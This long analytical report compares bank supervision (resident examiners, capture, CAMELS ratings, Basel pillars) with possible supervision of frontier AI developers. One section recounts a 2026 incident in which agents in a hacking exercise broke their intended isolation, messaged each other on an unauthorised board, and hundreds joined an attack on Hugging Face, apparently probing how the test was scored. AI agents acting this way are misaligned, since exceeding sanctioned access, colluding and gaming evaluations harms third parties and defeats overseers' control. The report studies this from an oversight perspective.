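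Suppose an AI supervisor had to decide whether to delay a model that would speed up drug discovery but might also help someone make a pathogen. The supervisor would be deciding for society how much of the benefit to give up to lower the risk. Wills proposes giving AI supervisors the power to delay releases. With that power, they would have the wide discretion that bank supervisors had in the 1960s, along with much stronger tools.

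Supporters of continuous supervision reply that the lack of metrics is a reason to prefer it. Finance has value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a given period, and nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to be damaged. AI researchers have not agreed on any equivalent. A detailed rule written now could write the wrong measure into law, while a supervisor can change methods as researchers learn more. Tarullo similarly argues that regulators may sensibly wait for experience with new bank products before setting numerical requirements, and that supervisors can deal with unusual risks in the meantime.

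The OCC already asks examiners to judge AI without a formula. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative levels of risk, with no required scoring system and no fixed controls for each level. Examiners consider, among other things, how much harm a system could do, whether that harm could be reversed, and how much the system acts on its own. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

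This is a good reply to someone who wants detailed rules now, but it doesn't show that supervisors would judge well. OCC examiners can rely on a large body of bank rules and can often estimate the cost of a mistake in dollars. An AI supervisor would have neither advantage in the hardest cases. The lack of metrics makes discretion useful, but it would also make it hard for Congress to tell a good decision from a bad one. Tarullo notes that critics can blame supervisors for almost any bank failure because the law states the purpose of supervision so vaguely. An AI supervisor who expected to be blamed for every accident might well be too restrictive.

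A legislature could reduce the problem by deciding itself which kinds of harm justify delaying a model and how strong the evidence must be. This would fit Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin mainly with principles and add more rules later, and it would give supervisors something to protect from the start.

### Other differences between banks and developers

Woods's own explanation for bank supervision fits AI developers badly. Most of the money people use is bank deposits, which are debts that banks owe. The public therefore has an interest in the health of the bank as a whole. A frontier developer could go bankrupt without causing a catastrophe, or make record profits while taking terrible risks. Woods thinks that bankers and supervisors at least partly share an interest in keeping a bank healthy, but an AI supervisor would have less reason to care whether the developer survived.

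Supervision might still suit AI developers for another reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how its developers behave, including how they train and test models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar case for regulating whole companies. Under this approach, examiners would study a company's conduct and mostly ignore its finances. Supervision has some precedent outside banking, since Woods reports that Britain is beginning to apply parts of it to energy and water.

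Banks also depend on the state in ways that developers do not. A bank that lost its charter or deposit insurance would quickly go out of business. Tarullo describes a milder source of pressure, which is that bank mergers need the agencies' approval. Mergers are often urgent, so a bank that wants one may fix its problems more diligently than it would after an ordinary reprimand.

A US developer needs no general licence to train or sell a model. Congress could create one, but it would not bring the developer anything as valuable as insured deposits, so the industry would have more reason to resist it than banks do. Revoking the licence of a company with millions of customers might also be too drastic to be a credible threat, as closing a bank often was for the early Comptrollers. The power to delay a single release seems more useful. Developers are in a hurry to release models, much as banks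 are to merge, and the delay could end once the company fixed the problem.

When bank supervisors fail, governments can cover many of the losses with money. Deposit insurance repays customers, and in 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury put more than $200 billion into hundreds of banks, according to a government audit that Tarullo cites. Damage to the wider economy can last much longer, but customers keep their savings and payments continue. Money could also cover some AI harms, such as the losses from an agent that pays the wrong people. But it could not recall a stolen model once thieves had copied it, or an engineered virus once it had begun to spread.

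Bank supervisors can tolerate occasional bank failures for the sake of lending. A supervisor trying to prevent irreversible harm from AI would have to act earlier and on weaker evidence, so it would also stop more projects that would have turned out to be harmless.

#### Information security

Giving supervisors access to AI developers' secrets creates a security risk that hardly arises with banks' loan files. If one agency kept sensitive material from every developer, a spy could get secrets from all of them by breaking into one place. The size of this risk depends on what supervisors take away. They would mostly need test results, incident logs and records of what models did. They could leave a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, at the developer's offices. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

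*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates developers' own security as broadly designed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not nation states. A foreign government might therefore already be able to steal a model, and supervisors would give it another way to do so. Supervisors could also press developers to fix their weaknesses, and the improvement might outweigh the added risk. But that would require the agency to protect its own files at least as well as the companies protect theirs, which a new and understaffed agency might struggle to do.

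#### Mission creep

An agency with access to every frontier developer would be a convenient place to send complaints about privacy, discrimination or children's safety. These problems may deserve attention, but handling them would take up the time of staff hired to prevent catastrophes. Hughes would limit his office to model safety at first, but that would not prevent its remit from growing later.

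It would help if another authority were clearly responsible for the other problems. Anthropic proposes that federal law override state law only on the safety functions it covers, leaving the states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Tarullo similarly says that bank supervisors should not steer banks away from legal activities that don't directly affect the banks' safety and soundness. Such a limit is easier to apply to banks, because supervisors can ask whether an activity makes a bank more likely to fail. People disagree about which harms from AI count as safety problems, so the law would have to name the ones the supervisor should deal with.

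## Continuous examination and resident examiners

### A year at a large bank

Examiners traditionally visited a bank once a year, reviewed its finances and operations, and judged its condition on a particular date. They still examine small US banks this way, but supervisors monitor the largest ones all year. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), written by staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how this continuous monitoring worked there but does not assess how well it was done.

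In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a separate team of 8 to 21 people for each of the largest firms, with an average of 12. A typical team worked with about nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or cash shortages. The Federal Reserve has since planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%, so the teams may now be smaller. The OCC has its own examiners at the national banks that belong to these firms. In 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a Government Accountability Office audit.

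At the New York Fed, the leader of a supervisory team dealt with the chief executive and directors of the bank it oversaw. The team's financial analysts met the chief financial officer, and other members followed the main businesses or matters such as executive pay. The risk specialists talked to the bank's risk managers and internal auditors.

The year began with a list of the main risks facing the bank. The team leader used it to draw up a supervisory plan, which the bank never saw. The plan named the topics to study closely and ideally left some time for surprises. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve set the final priorities and reviewed the plan twice a year.

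Much of the team's work was reading and asking questions. The bank sent daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the team could demand any other document the bank produced. Papers written for the directors were especially useful because they showed what the bank's decision makers knew. Nobody could read everything closely, so the team looked mainly for changes. In meetings, supervisors often asked several people the same question, since conflicting answers can point to a problem. They might also ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

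To look more closely at something, the team could open a targeted examination, which concentrates on one activity or risk. The team wrote to the bank to request information and set out the questions it wanted to answer. It might then test individual transactions to see whether staff had followed the bank's own policies. Other supervisors reviewed the conclusions before the team presented them to the bank, first at a meeting and then in a formal report. Teams often preferred a less formal inquiry, which could involve the same work and lead to the same demands but was quicker to start. Formal examinations of single firms took up only about 13% of staff time in 2014. The law requires the OCC to examine each large bank in full at least once every 12 months, which it does through a series of targeted examinations.

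In a horizontal review, supervisors examine the same issue at several banks. The Federal Reserve's 2016 review of banks' capital planning covered 33 firms. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that about half of supervisory teams' work involved more than one firm. An examiner who has seen only one bank's method for estimating losses may not realise that it is unusually weak. Comparing banks can also reveal that many have made the same bet, which may look harmless at any single bank.

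Supervisors can postpone examinations without ending their other work. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, May 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and the OCC were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks. The banks were busy looking for weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model might expose. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, thought his bank had hundreds of people working on this full time, and an examination would probably have needed some of them.

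The report's unnamed sources said that examiners were still discussing cyber risks with the banks and that the delay did not mean less oversight. This is plausible, because the teams could still read reports and hold meetings. But outsiders could not check, and the OCC declined to comment.

### Continuous, dedicated and resident

Supervision is continuous if supervisors receive information throughout the year, and dedicated if the same people concentrate on one firm. Resident examiners usually also work in the firm's building, but a team can provide continuous, dedicated supervision without being resident.

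The New York Fed assigned more of its risk specialists to single banks at about the same time as it started moving its supervisory teams out of the banks' offices. Before 2011, the specialists moved from bank to bank as projects required, and fewer than 5% of them spent most of their time on one firm. After a reorganisation, that share rose above 30%. The teams had spent roughly 90% of their hours on site in the previous decade, but only about 55% in 2014, and the New York Fed was bringing them back to its own offices permanently. By then the teams could access the banks' systems remotely, and officials also hoped that sitting together would help them share information and stay independent.

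The OCC also planned to move examiners out of banks. In 2013, international reviewers had advised it to use shared offices where practical, warning that examiners could become stale and too familiar with a bank's middle managers. Comptroller Joseph Otting dropped the plan in 2017 because he considered it impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. GAO found that the OCC's risk office had not formally analysed how his decision might affect examiners' independence. British supervisors tend not to have permanent desks at banks.

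If examiners can read a bank's files from their own offices, basing them at the bank adds little beyond easier conversation. At an AI developer, security may require examiners to test models on the premises, but they could do that during visits and work elsewhere the rest of the time.

### Confidential supervisory information

Supervisors keep secret most of what they learn about a bank and most of what they tell it to fix. Lawyers call this material confidential supervisory information. A bank will hand over embarrassing documents more readily if it knows that competitors and journalists won't see them. Secrecy also protects depositors, because news of a serious weakness could start a run before the bank could fix the problem.

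The public sees very little of examiners' work. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,540 supervisory actions to the largest firms it supervises. Nearly all were confidential, and most of those were matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are written findings of a weakness that the bank must correct. Only about 20 were formal actions, most of which the Federal Reserve publishes.

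Secrecy can also hide the supervisors' own mistakes. Tarullo argues that senior officials have trouble checking what their examiners do, and that Congress and the public have trouble checking the senior officials. Even GAO, which had the legal authority to look inside the OCC, could not reconstruct some decisions. In two of the three large-bank examinations whose papers it read, examiners had proposed MRAs that were left out of the final letter to the bank, and the papers did not explain how the team had made that decision.

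The OCC's policy required teams to delete earlier drafts. One letter had reached its ninth version, and only that version survived. OCC officials said that deleting drafts made important documents easier to find. The teams may have had good reasons for dropping the MRAs, but an auditor could not tell without the earlier drafts.

The OCC rejected GAO's advice to keep the drafts, but it later changed its forms so that examiners must record why they left a proposed MRA out of the final letter. GAO accepted this as a solution. It is a sensible compromise because it lets auditors read the file without making it public.

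A supervisor of AI developers would also need to keep some information secret, because developers have commercial secrets and criminals could exploit an unrepaired flaw in a model's safeguards. But an AI developer has no depositors who might rush to withdraw their money, so the supervisor could publish more than a bank supervisor does, for example by releasing each finding once the company had fixed the problem.

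### Capture

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the firms it oversees. Continuous supervision is especially vulnerable to capture because the same officials deal with the same managers for years and have wide discretion over what to demand.

Material capture works through rewards, above all the prospect of a better-paid job. From 2015 to 2017, 610 people left the OCC for reasons other than retirement. Only 155 of them answered its exit survey, and about 65% of those were going to the private sector, though not necessarily to banks.

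When an employee leaves for a bank they recently examined, the OCC has an examiner from another bank's team reread the employee's work for signs of favouritism. It did 16 of these reviews in the three years, and one led to a referral to the Treasury's inspector general over a possible ethics violation. A single referral is reassuring, but the reviewers could read only what remained in the files.

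An examiner's favour to a bank may also be too small to notice. Examiners can give a bank an informal recommendation, which it is free to ignore, instead of a matter requiring attention (MRA). Some bankers earn bonuses for avoiding MRAs, so the examiner's choice can affect their pay. OCC policy forbids examiners to use recommendations as a gentler first step when a problem deserves an MRA. GAO wanted the OCC to track recommendations to check that examiners follow this policy. The OCC still disagreed in 2022, arguing that banks don't have to act on recommendations and that its own reviews had found no misuse.

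Cultural capture can happen without any reward, because examiners depend on bankers for information, come to value good relations with them, and may gradually adopt their view of which risks are normal. After the 2007–2009 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what its supervisors had got wrong. His 2009 report, based largely on interviews, described supervisors who deferred to banks and employees who were reluctant to contradict their superiors. Interviews conducted after a disaster are likely to overstate how clearly people saw it coming. Still, the pattern Beim described is a serious problem for resident supervision, because an examiner who notices a danger has to raise it with both the bank and their own superiors.

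Bankers can also bypass examiners by contacting senior officials directly. GAO interviewed 69 of the OCC's large-bank staff, and six said that some senior officials preferred to deal with the bank themselves in these cases and might not tell the examination team. GAO did not claim that its sample represented the whole staff. The OCC did not require senior officials to record these contacts, so nobody could say how common they were.

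#### Do the remedies work?

Rotating examiners is the most common remedy for capture. The Federal Reserve, like the OCC, limits lead supervisors to five years, with occasional extensions. Team leaders at the New York Fed stayed about 2.3 years on average. In 2024, GAO found that the FDIC did not require the case managers who oversaw its large banks to rotate, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

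The OCC's rotation rule covered only 23% of the large-bank staff in 2018, because the rest worked under a union agreement that did not include it. It also let a team leader within a bank stay for ten years, then lead a different team at the same bank for ten more. But under stricter rotation, a supervisor who leaves after two years may only just have learned how the bank works, and the bank's managers will know far more than the replacement.

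Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do after they leave. Federal law, for instance, bars certain senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. Longer bans on taking industry jobs would further reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but would also deter good recruits. This would hurt an AI supervisor more than a bank supervisor, because many qualified people would expect to work for a frontier developer at some point.

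Other remedies make it harder for one sympathetic examiner to help a bank. Several officials can review each finding, and horizontal reviews bring in people with no ties to the bank. At one regional Federal Reserve Bank, a note-taker recorded disagreements when supervisors discussed their findings. The OCC told GAO that documenting its internal discussions would take time away from examining banks.

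Tarullo raises a related worry that agencies may discourage the judgment that makes supervision worthwhile if they direct their examiners' work too closely. A short note explaining why a team dropped a finding seems worth the effort, but a complete record of every discussion might lead examiners to share their frank opinions only in unrecorded conversations.

There is little evidence that these remedies prevent capture. GAO checked whether the OCC had suitable policies and followed them, but not whether the policies made examiners tougher. The OCC used cruder measures to assess its risk of capture, looking at the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners had rotated on time. It has since added ethics problems involving departing staff. The remedies are reasonable precautions, but a new agency should not assume that they will be enough.

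### What an AI examiner would read

An examiner at a frontier developer could work through much the same cycle, with different documents:

- **Evaluation results.** The examiner would want the tests that the company did not publish as well as those it did, and an explanation whenever staff repeated a test and got a more comfortable answer.
- **Incident logs.** These would show what went wrong, how long the company took to notice, and whether the same fault kept returning.
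- **Records of internal use.** They would show which unreleased models the company's staff were using, and what those models could do without a person's approval.
- **Minutes of release decisions.** Like a bank's board papers, they would show what the decision makers knew and who objected.

The examiner would usually begin with the company's own process for managing risk and look more closely where something seemed odd, perhaps by asking to see a test with a surprising result repeated. The examiner might also read samples of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Some companies have already shown this material to outside evaluators.

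Examiners would struggle more with the volume of material than they do at a bank, because AI agents can produce more text in a day than a team could read in a year. They would have to rely on summaries and automatic alerts, most of them designed by the company, and check samples of the original records. Employees could also keep awkward matters out of the records by discussing them in person. Financial firms have to keep business messages on company systems so that supervisors can read them later. A similar rule for AI developers would help, but it could not prevent unrecorded conversations.

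Horizontal reviews, which compare the same practice across several firms, may be the most useful technique to borrow. A supervisor could ask every frontier developer how it keeps a model under test from reaching the internet. With so few companies, the comparison would be rough, but it would show whether one was much less careful than the others. The supervisor would have to share what it learned without revealing one company's secrets to another.

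### Embedded evaluators

The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Amodei's September pledge to host outside evaluators. These evaluators might work on site and read the same files as a resident examiner would, but their position would be quite different.

A bank examiner has a legal right to documents, while an invited evaluator sees what the company agrees to show. Amodei has promised detailed access, and a company that wants to prove its good faith might give evaluators more than a cautious legislature would require. But the company could reduce that access later, perhaps when a release is running late.

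Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a public agency, the evaluator works for an outside organisation that needs the AI company's cooperation to do its job. If the company also chose or paid that organisation, the evaluators would have a motive to stay on good terms with the company even if none of them wanted a job there.

Invited evaluators cannot compel a developer to fix what they find, so the right to publish matters more to them than to bank examiners, who have legal authority. Evaluators have some influence if they can tell the public that a company ignored a serious warning, but if the company can block publication, they can do little except resign.

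The White House has pressed the companies that signed its September accord to appoint the outside auditors they promised. An embedded evaluator would follow a company's work from day to day, but an auditor who reviews its controls from time to time might not.

### What a resident examiner might have noticed in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a rough test of what a resident examiner could add. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July, during an exercise to measure how well they could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

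METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

A resident examiner would probably have missed the attack while it was happening. It began on a Saturday, and nobody could have read 70,000 messages in time to stop it. Only an automatic alarm, with someone on duty to respond, would have been fast enough.

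The examiner would have had a better chance in the months before the attack. In a targeted examination of hacking tests, the examiner could have asked how OpenAI knew the agents were isolated, who had tried to prove otherwise, and who would get a warning if the agents began to communicate. Asking these questions would not have required predicting what the agents would do. Weak answers would have been a reason to demand repairs before the next large test. This assumes the team would have chosen to examine test isolation rather than one of a dozen other worrying subjects, a choice that is much more obvious after the attack.

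An examiner might also have helped in the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's conclusion. An examiner who knew which hacking tests were running that weekend could have immediately asked OpenAI whether its agents were involved and insisted on a written answer. OpenAI's staff may already have been asking the same question, in which case the examiner would have saved little time.

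An embedded evaluator with good access could have done most of this. But a government supervisor with teams at every frontier developer could also have asked the other companies that same week whether their tests had the same weakness. METR's findings did not appear until 26 August.

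## Supervisory ratings and the grading of management

An examination team may learn thousands of things about a bank in a year, but the team's superiors and the bank's directors mostly need to know how worried to be. US supervisors therefore sum up their findings in a rating. One part of the rating is a grade for the bank's management, and many bankers think this grade counts for too much.

### The six components

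Supervisors grade a bank on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS:

- Capital adequacy: whether the owners' stake is large enough to absorb unexpected losses.
- Asset quality: how likely borrowers are to repay, and how carefully the bank lends.
- Management: how well directors and managers identify and control the bank's risks.
- Earnings: whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank and build up its capital.
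- Liquidity: whether the bank can pay out cash on time without selling assets at a heavy loss.
- Sensitivity to market risk: how much a change in interest rates or other prices could hurt the bank.

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), in which federal and state supervisors agree on common standards, adopted the system in 1979. It added the sixth component in 1996, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026).

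Each component gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5, and the bank as a whole gets a composite rating on the same scale. A composite of 1 means supervisors have no cause for concern. At 3, the bank needs more supervision than usual but will probably survive. Failure is a distinct possibility at 4 and highly probable at 5.

Examiners use judgment to set the composite rating instead of averaging the components, and they can give more weight to whichever component matters most at a particular bank. A bank that gets a 2 for everything except liquidity, where it gets a 4, has an average of 2.3. That looks healthy, but the bank may be unable to pay its depositors next month. Under the guidance, a bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, so this bank would normally get a composite of 3 or worse.

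### What a low rating costs a bank

US law treats a bank as "well managed" if it has a composite rating of 1 or 2 and at least a satisfactory grade for management. A company that owns banks can enter businesses such as underwriting securities only if it and each of its banks have this status. The status also lets the company buy certain financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first. A 3 for management can therefore delay an expansion even when the bank's finances are good.

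A poor rating also brings more frequent examinations. Banks that the Federal Reserve supervises can go 18 months between full examinations, instead of 12, if they have less than $6 billion in assets and meet several other conditions, including a rating of 1 or 2 for both management and the composite, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). The FDIC uses the ratings in setting insurance premiums, so a bank with a worse rating usually pays more. A composite rating of 4 leads to formal enforcement action in most cases.

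Banks seem to lend less after a downgrade. The FFIEC cites a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues, who found substantially slower loan growth at downgraded banks after trying to control for other causes. In a 2016 study, Kiser and colleagues found that business and commercial property lending grew less at small banks downgraded during the financial crisis than at banks that kept healthy ratings. It is hard to tell how much of this the ratings caused, since a troubled bank has other reasons to lend less.

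### The rating for the largest banks

The Federal Reserve uses a separate rating system for the holding companies of large banks, mainly those with at least $100 billion in assets. Each company gets one of four grades for capital, for liquidity, and for governance and controls, but no composite grade. The top two grades are "Broadly Meets Expectations" and "Conditionally Meets Expectations". "Deficient-1" means that weaknesses put the company's future soundness at significant risk but do not yet materially threaten its present condition. "Deficient-2" means that weaknesses materially threaten its present condition or have already made it unsafe.

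From 2018, a company with a single Deficient-1 grade lost its well-managed status, however good its other grades were. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to end this rule, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). A company can now keep the status with one Deficient-1, but it still loses it with two, or with one Deficient-2. The board also stopped presuming that a Deficient-1 would lead to enforcement action, though supervisors can still take action if they think the facts justify it.

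In its Federal Register notice (2025), the board argued that a company with one Deficient-1 is generally strong enough to get through a bad period. It added that none of its other rating systems let one component decide the overall result. Opponents answered that a Deficient-1 is worse than anything a CAMELS composite of 2 allows, because a bank with a 2 has only moderate weaknesses that its managers can correct. They also argued that the governance and controls rating is in effect a management grade, which the law requires to be satisfactory.

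The board replied that this rating system has never contained a management grade. That may settle the legal point, but a company can now count as well managed while poor governance puts its soundness at significant risk, which is an odd use of the term. Governor Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the change, said it "effectively redefines the term 'well managed'", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating System for Large Financial Institutions*.

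*Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed by mid-2026, up sharply from 2024. The new definition probably explains part of the increase, since a bank with one Deficient-1 rating could regain the status without fixing anything.

### How examiners grade management

To grade management under CAMELS, examiners ask how closely the directors oversee the bank and whether risk reports are accurate and timely. They check whether the bank's auditors and internal controls would catch a serious mistake. They also look for excessive pay, conflicts of interest and a dominant person nobody dares to contradict. Under the 1996 standards, they also consider whether the bank has people ready to replace its leaders and how it responded to earlier criticism from supervisors.

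The financial components also involve judgment. A bank with more capital than the rules require can still get a 3 for capital if its business is unusually risky. But if a bank disputes its grade for asset quality, its managers and the examiners can go through the loans one by one. There is less to check when the dispute is about management, because two experienced examiners could read the same board minutes and disagree about whether a quiet board was satisfied or passive.

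Critics of the management grade say that examiners penalise healthy banks for poor paperwork. The FFIEC partly agrees, noting that findings from specialist reviews of areas such as computer systems and money-laundering controls often affect the management grade. These findings can help lower a bank's rating even when they reveal no material financial risk.

Defenders reply that bad management shows up before losses do. By the time careless lending lowers the asset-quality grade, the bad loans are already on the books. Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that regulators would miss clear signs of future problems if they scrutinized management less. Both sides cite Silicon Valley Bank. Defenders note that its parent company would have counted as well managed under the 2025 rule, while critics argue that its supervisors pursued minor management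 issues and neglected capital and liquidity.

#### Does management count for too much?

The agencies analysed CAMELS ratings from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that the management rating had influenced the composite rating more than any other component, especially in recent years. This fits the bankers' complaint, and under the 1996 standards, examiners are supposed to give management "special consideration".

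But the pattern has another possible explanation. An examiner who finds many bad loans will lower the grade for asset quality, and may then lower the management grade too because managers approved the loans. If examiners do this for every kind of problem, the management grade will follow the composite closely even if they give it no extra weight. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, objects to this "double counting", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). He thinks each component should add something that the others do not. Giving management less weight would not fix this, because its grade would still reflect problems already counted in the others.

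#### Do the grades predict trouble?

Correia and colleagues found in 2025 that supervisory ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone, according to the FFIEC, which does not report the size of the difference. Examiners seem to know something that the accounts do not show. But the finding concerns ratings in general, so the extra information could come from reading loan files rather than judging managers.

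A more direct test would compare banks with identical financial grades and different management grades, and count how many in each group later got into trouble. The results would still be hard to interpret. If a bank survived because a 3 for management prompted it to fix its controls, the grade would look like a false alarm, and management grades would seem less useful than they are. A low grade might also cause some trouble by restricting the bank's growth, which would make the grades seem more useful than they are.

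### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026, the FFIEC proposed the first revision of CAMELS since 1996. The proposal would keep the six components and the scale but end the "special consideration" given to management. Examiners would no longer consider succession or the bank's response to earlier criticism in grading management. They would generally give management a 3 or worse only if its weaknesses created "material financial risk". Serious lawbreaking, unreliable financial reports or a failure to safeguard assets could also justify a 3.

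Dropping the response to examiners' criticism from the management grade seems a mistake, because it is one of the few parts examiners can check objectively. They know what they told the bank to fix and can see whether it did.

Examiners can now consider factors that are not on the official list for each component. The proposal would let them do so only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had changed, and would require them to write down their reasons. Written reasons are useful because they show senior officials what examiners are worried about. But limiting when examiners can consider unlisted factors could discourage them from raising a danger that nobody had anticipated.

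FDIC chairman Travis Hill supports the proposal because it would shift attention from how a bank manages risks to the risks themselves. The agencies admit that managers might neglect controls that no longer affected their rating, but they expect the harm to be modest.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the term "material financial risk" was ambiguous. Suppose a bank cannot measure how much it would lose if interest rates rose. One examiner might regard that as a material risk in itself, while another might wait for evidence that the losses would be large. The second reading would remove most of the early warning that defenders of the management grade value.

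The comment period ended on 17 August. In October, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, spoke of work on ratings as still under way, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The OCC and the FDIC had already taken a similar approach in August, in a separate rule on unsafe practices. The rule defines harm to a bank's financial condition by its effect on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which are all the CAMELS components except management, as Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* points out.

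### A rating for an AI developer

A supervisor could rate AI developers on the same 1 to 5 scale, with different components. The five below are one possible set. A developer rated 2 may still have moderate weaknesses, while one rated 4 has serious problems that need prompt correction.

| Component | Evidence for a 2 | Evidence for a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company runs every test in its safety framework, and outsiders who repeat the tests get similar results | Staff skip tests when a release is late, or cannot explain why an alarming result went away |
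| Safeguards | Hired attackers need weeks to get past them, and the company fixes what they find | Attackers succeed within hours, and the same trick still works months later |
| Security | Few people can copy the model's weights, and staff quickly notice a practice theft | Many contractors can copy the weights, and nobody notices a practice theft |
| Incident handling | Staff record near misses as well as accidents, and check that repairs work | The company learns of incidents from outsiders, and the same fault keeps returning |
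| Governance | The head of safety can stop a release, and directors hear of every exception to the rules | Executives override safety reviews, and directors find out late or never |

Alder, a hypothetical developer, has excellent tests. Outside experts repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities and get the same results. Hired attackers spend three weeks trying to break its safeguards and find two gaps, which Alder closes within days. Its security and incident handling are sound apart from a few late repairs.

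But Alder's safety framework forbids releasing a model before the safety team finishes its review. The chief executive has broken this rule twice in the past year to get ahead of a competitor, and the directors found out months later. The safety team completed both reviews after the releases and found nothing wrong.

Alder might get a 1 for risk assessment, a 2 each for safeguards, security and incident handling, and a 4 for governance. The examiners could also lower the risk assessment grade because two reviews finished too late, but the testing was good, and the fault lay with an executive who would not wait for it. Recording the problem only under governance avoids the double counting that Gould dislikes.

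The average is 2.2. If examiners followed the CAMELS guidance, the 4 for governance would normally rule out a composite of 2, so Alder would get a 3. That seems right, because the supervisor can learn little from good test results on past models about whether the chief executive will wait for the results next time, when the model may be more dangerous.

Alder would object that neither release harmed anyone. But nobody at the company knew the models were safe when the chief executive released them.

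Bank supervisors would disagree about this case too. If a 4 for governance is roughly equivalent to a Deficient-1, Alder would have lost its good standing under the Federal Reserve's old rule for large banks but would keep it under the current one. Under a version of the FFIEC's proposal, examiners would first have to show that the early releases created a material risk. They probably could if the models were much more capable than earlier ones, but not if the models were minor updates.

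The rating would also need consequences. Well-managed status is a useful example, because a bank that loses it needs permission for things it could previously do freely. If the law gave the supervisor power over releases, a developer rated 1 or 2 would only have to notify the supervisor before releasing a model, while Alder would need approval. Alder could regain the freedom to release without approval by letting the head of safety stop a release and showing, over the next few models, that executives respected the decision.

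#### Mostly a grade for management

Five of the six CAMELS components mainly concern a bank's finances, and the sixth grades management. A similar rating for AI developers would depend mostly on management. Testers can check safeguards and security directly by attacking them, but much of the other evidence is about how people run the company. The complaint that management grades are subjective would therefore apply to most of the rating.

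Researchers can test whether CAMELS ratings predict bank failures by comparing them with later failures, but there have been too few AI disasters to test grades of AI developers the same way. A new supervisor could at least have two teams grade the same developer separately. Agreement between the teams would not prove that the grades predicted harm, but frequent disagreement would be a good reason not to attach penalties to the grades.

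### Secret or published

Supervisors tell a bank's directors and senior managers its CAMELS rating but do not publish it. As Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS reform arrives* (2026) points out, banks therefore generally cannot challenge their ratings in public. Outsiders learn only aggregate figures, such as the share of large banks that are well managed.

Publishing only the number of AI developers with each rating would reveal either too little or too much about them. If a supervisor announced that four of five companies had good ratings, journalists would try to identify the fifth.

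The case for publishing ratings is stronger for AI developers than for banks, because AI developers face no danger of a run. Published ratings would help customers, investors and insurers put pressure on a careless company, and would let the public judge whether the supervisor was too lenient. But a company about to sell shares would fight hard against a published 4, and examiners who dreaded that fight might settle for a 3. Thieves could also use a poor security grade to choose which company to attack. A sensible compromise would be to publish the composite rating and the governance grade, with a short explanation and the company's reply, and to withhold the security grade until the company had fixed the problem. Even then, thieves might infer weak security from a poor composite rating beside a good governance grade.

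Private groups already grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had a panel of experts give letter grades to seven companies for the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. SaferAI, another non-profit, focuses more narrowly on how well companies manage risk and scores them in percentages.

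These grades let the public compare companies, but the graders rely mostly on what companies publish or choose to tell them. They can mark down a company that hasn't promised to finish its safety reviews before release, but they usually cannot see whether executives keep such a promise. Alder has a good framework and excellent test results, so it would probably do well in a published index. Only someone with access to its internal records would discover the two early releases.

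## Supervisory review of a firm's own risk assessment

Examiners can't identify every risk at a large bank themselves. International bank standards therefore require the bank to assess its own risks first and the supervisor to check that assessment. Some AI developers already publish assessments of their own risks, so an AI supervisor could start with those.

### The three Basel pillars

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on common standards that each country writes into its own rules. In 2004 it arranged them in three pillars, according to Toronto Centre's *Pillar 2 and Beyond*. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital, using the risk weights described earlier. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review a bank's own assessment of its risks and may demand more capital or better controls. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish figures on their capital and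 risks so that investors can judge them. IFLR's *PRIMER* calls Pillar 2 the "principles-based" complement to the "rules-based" Pillar 1.

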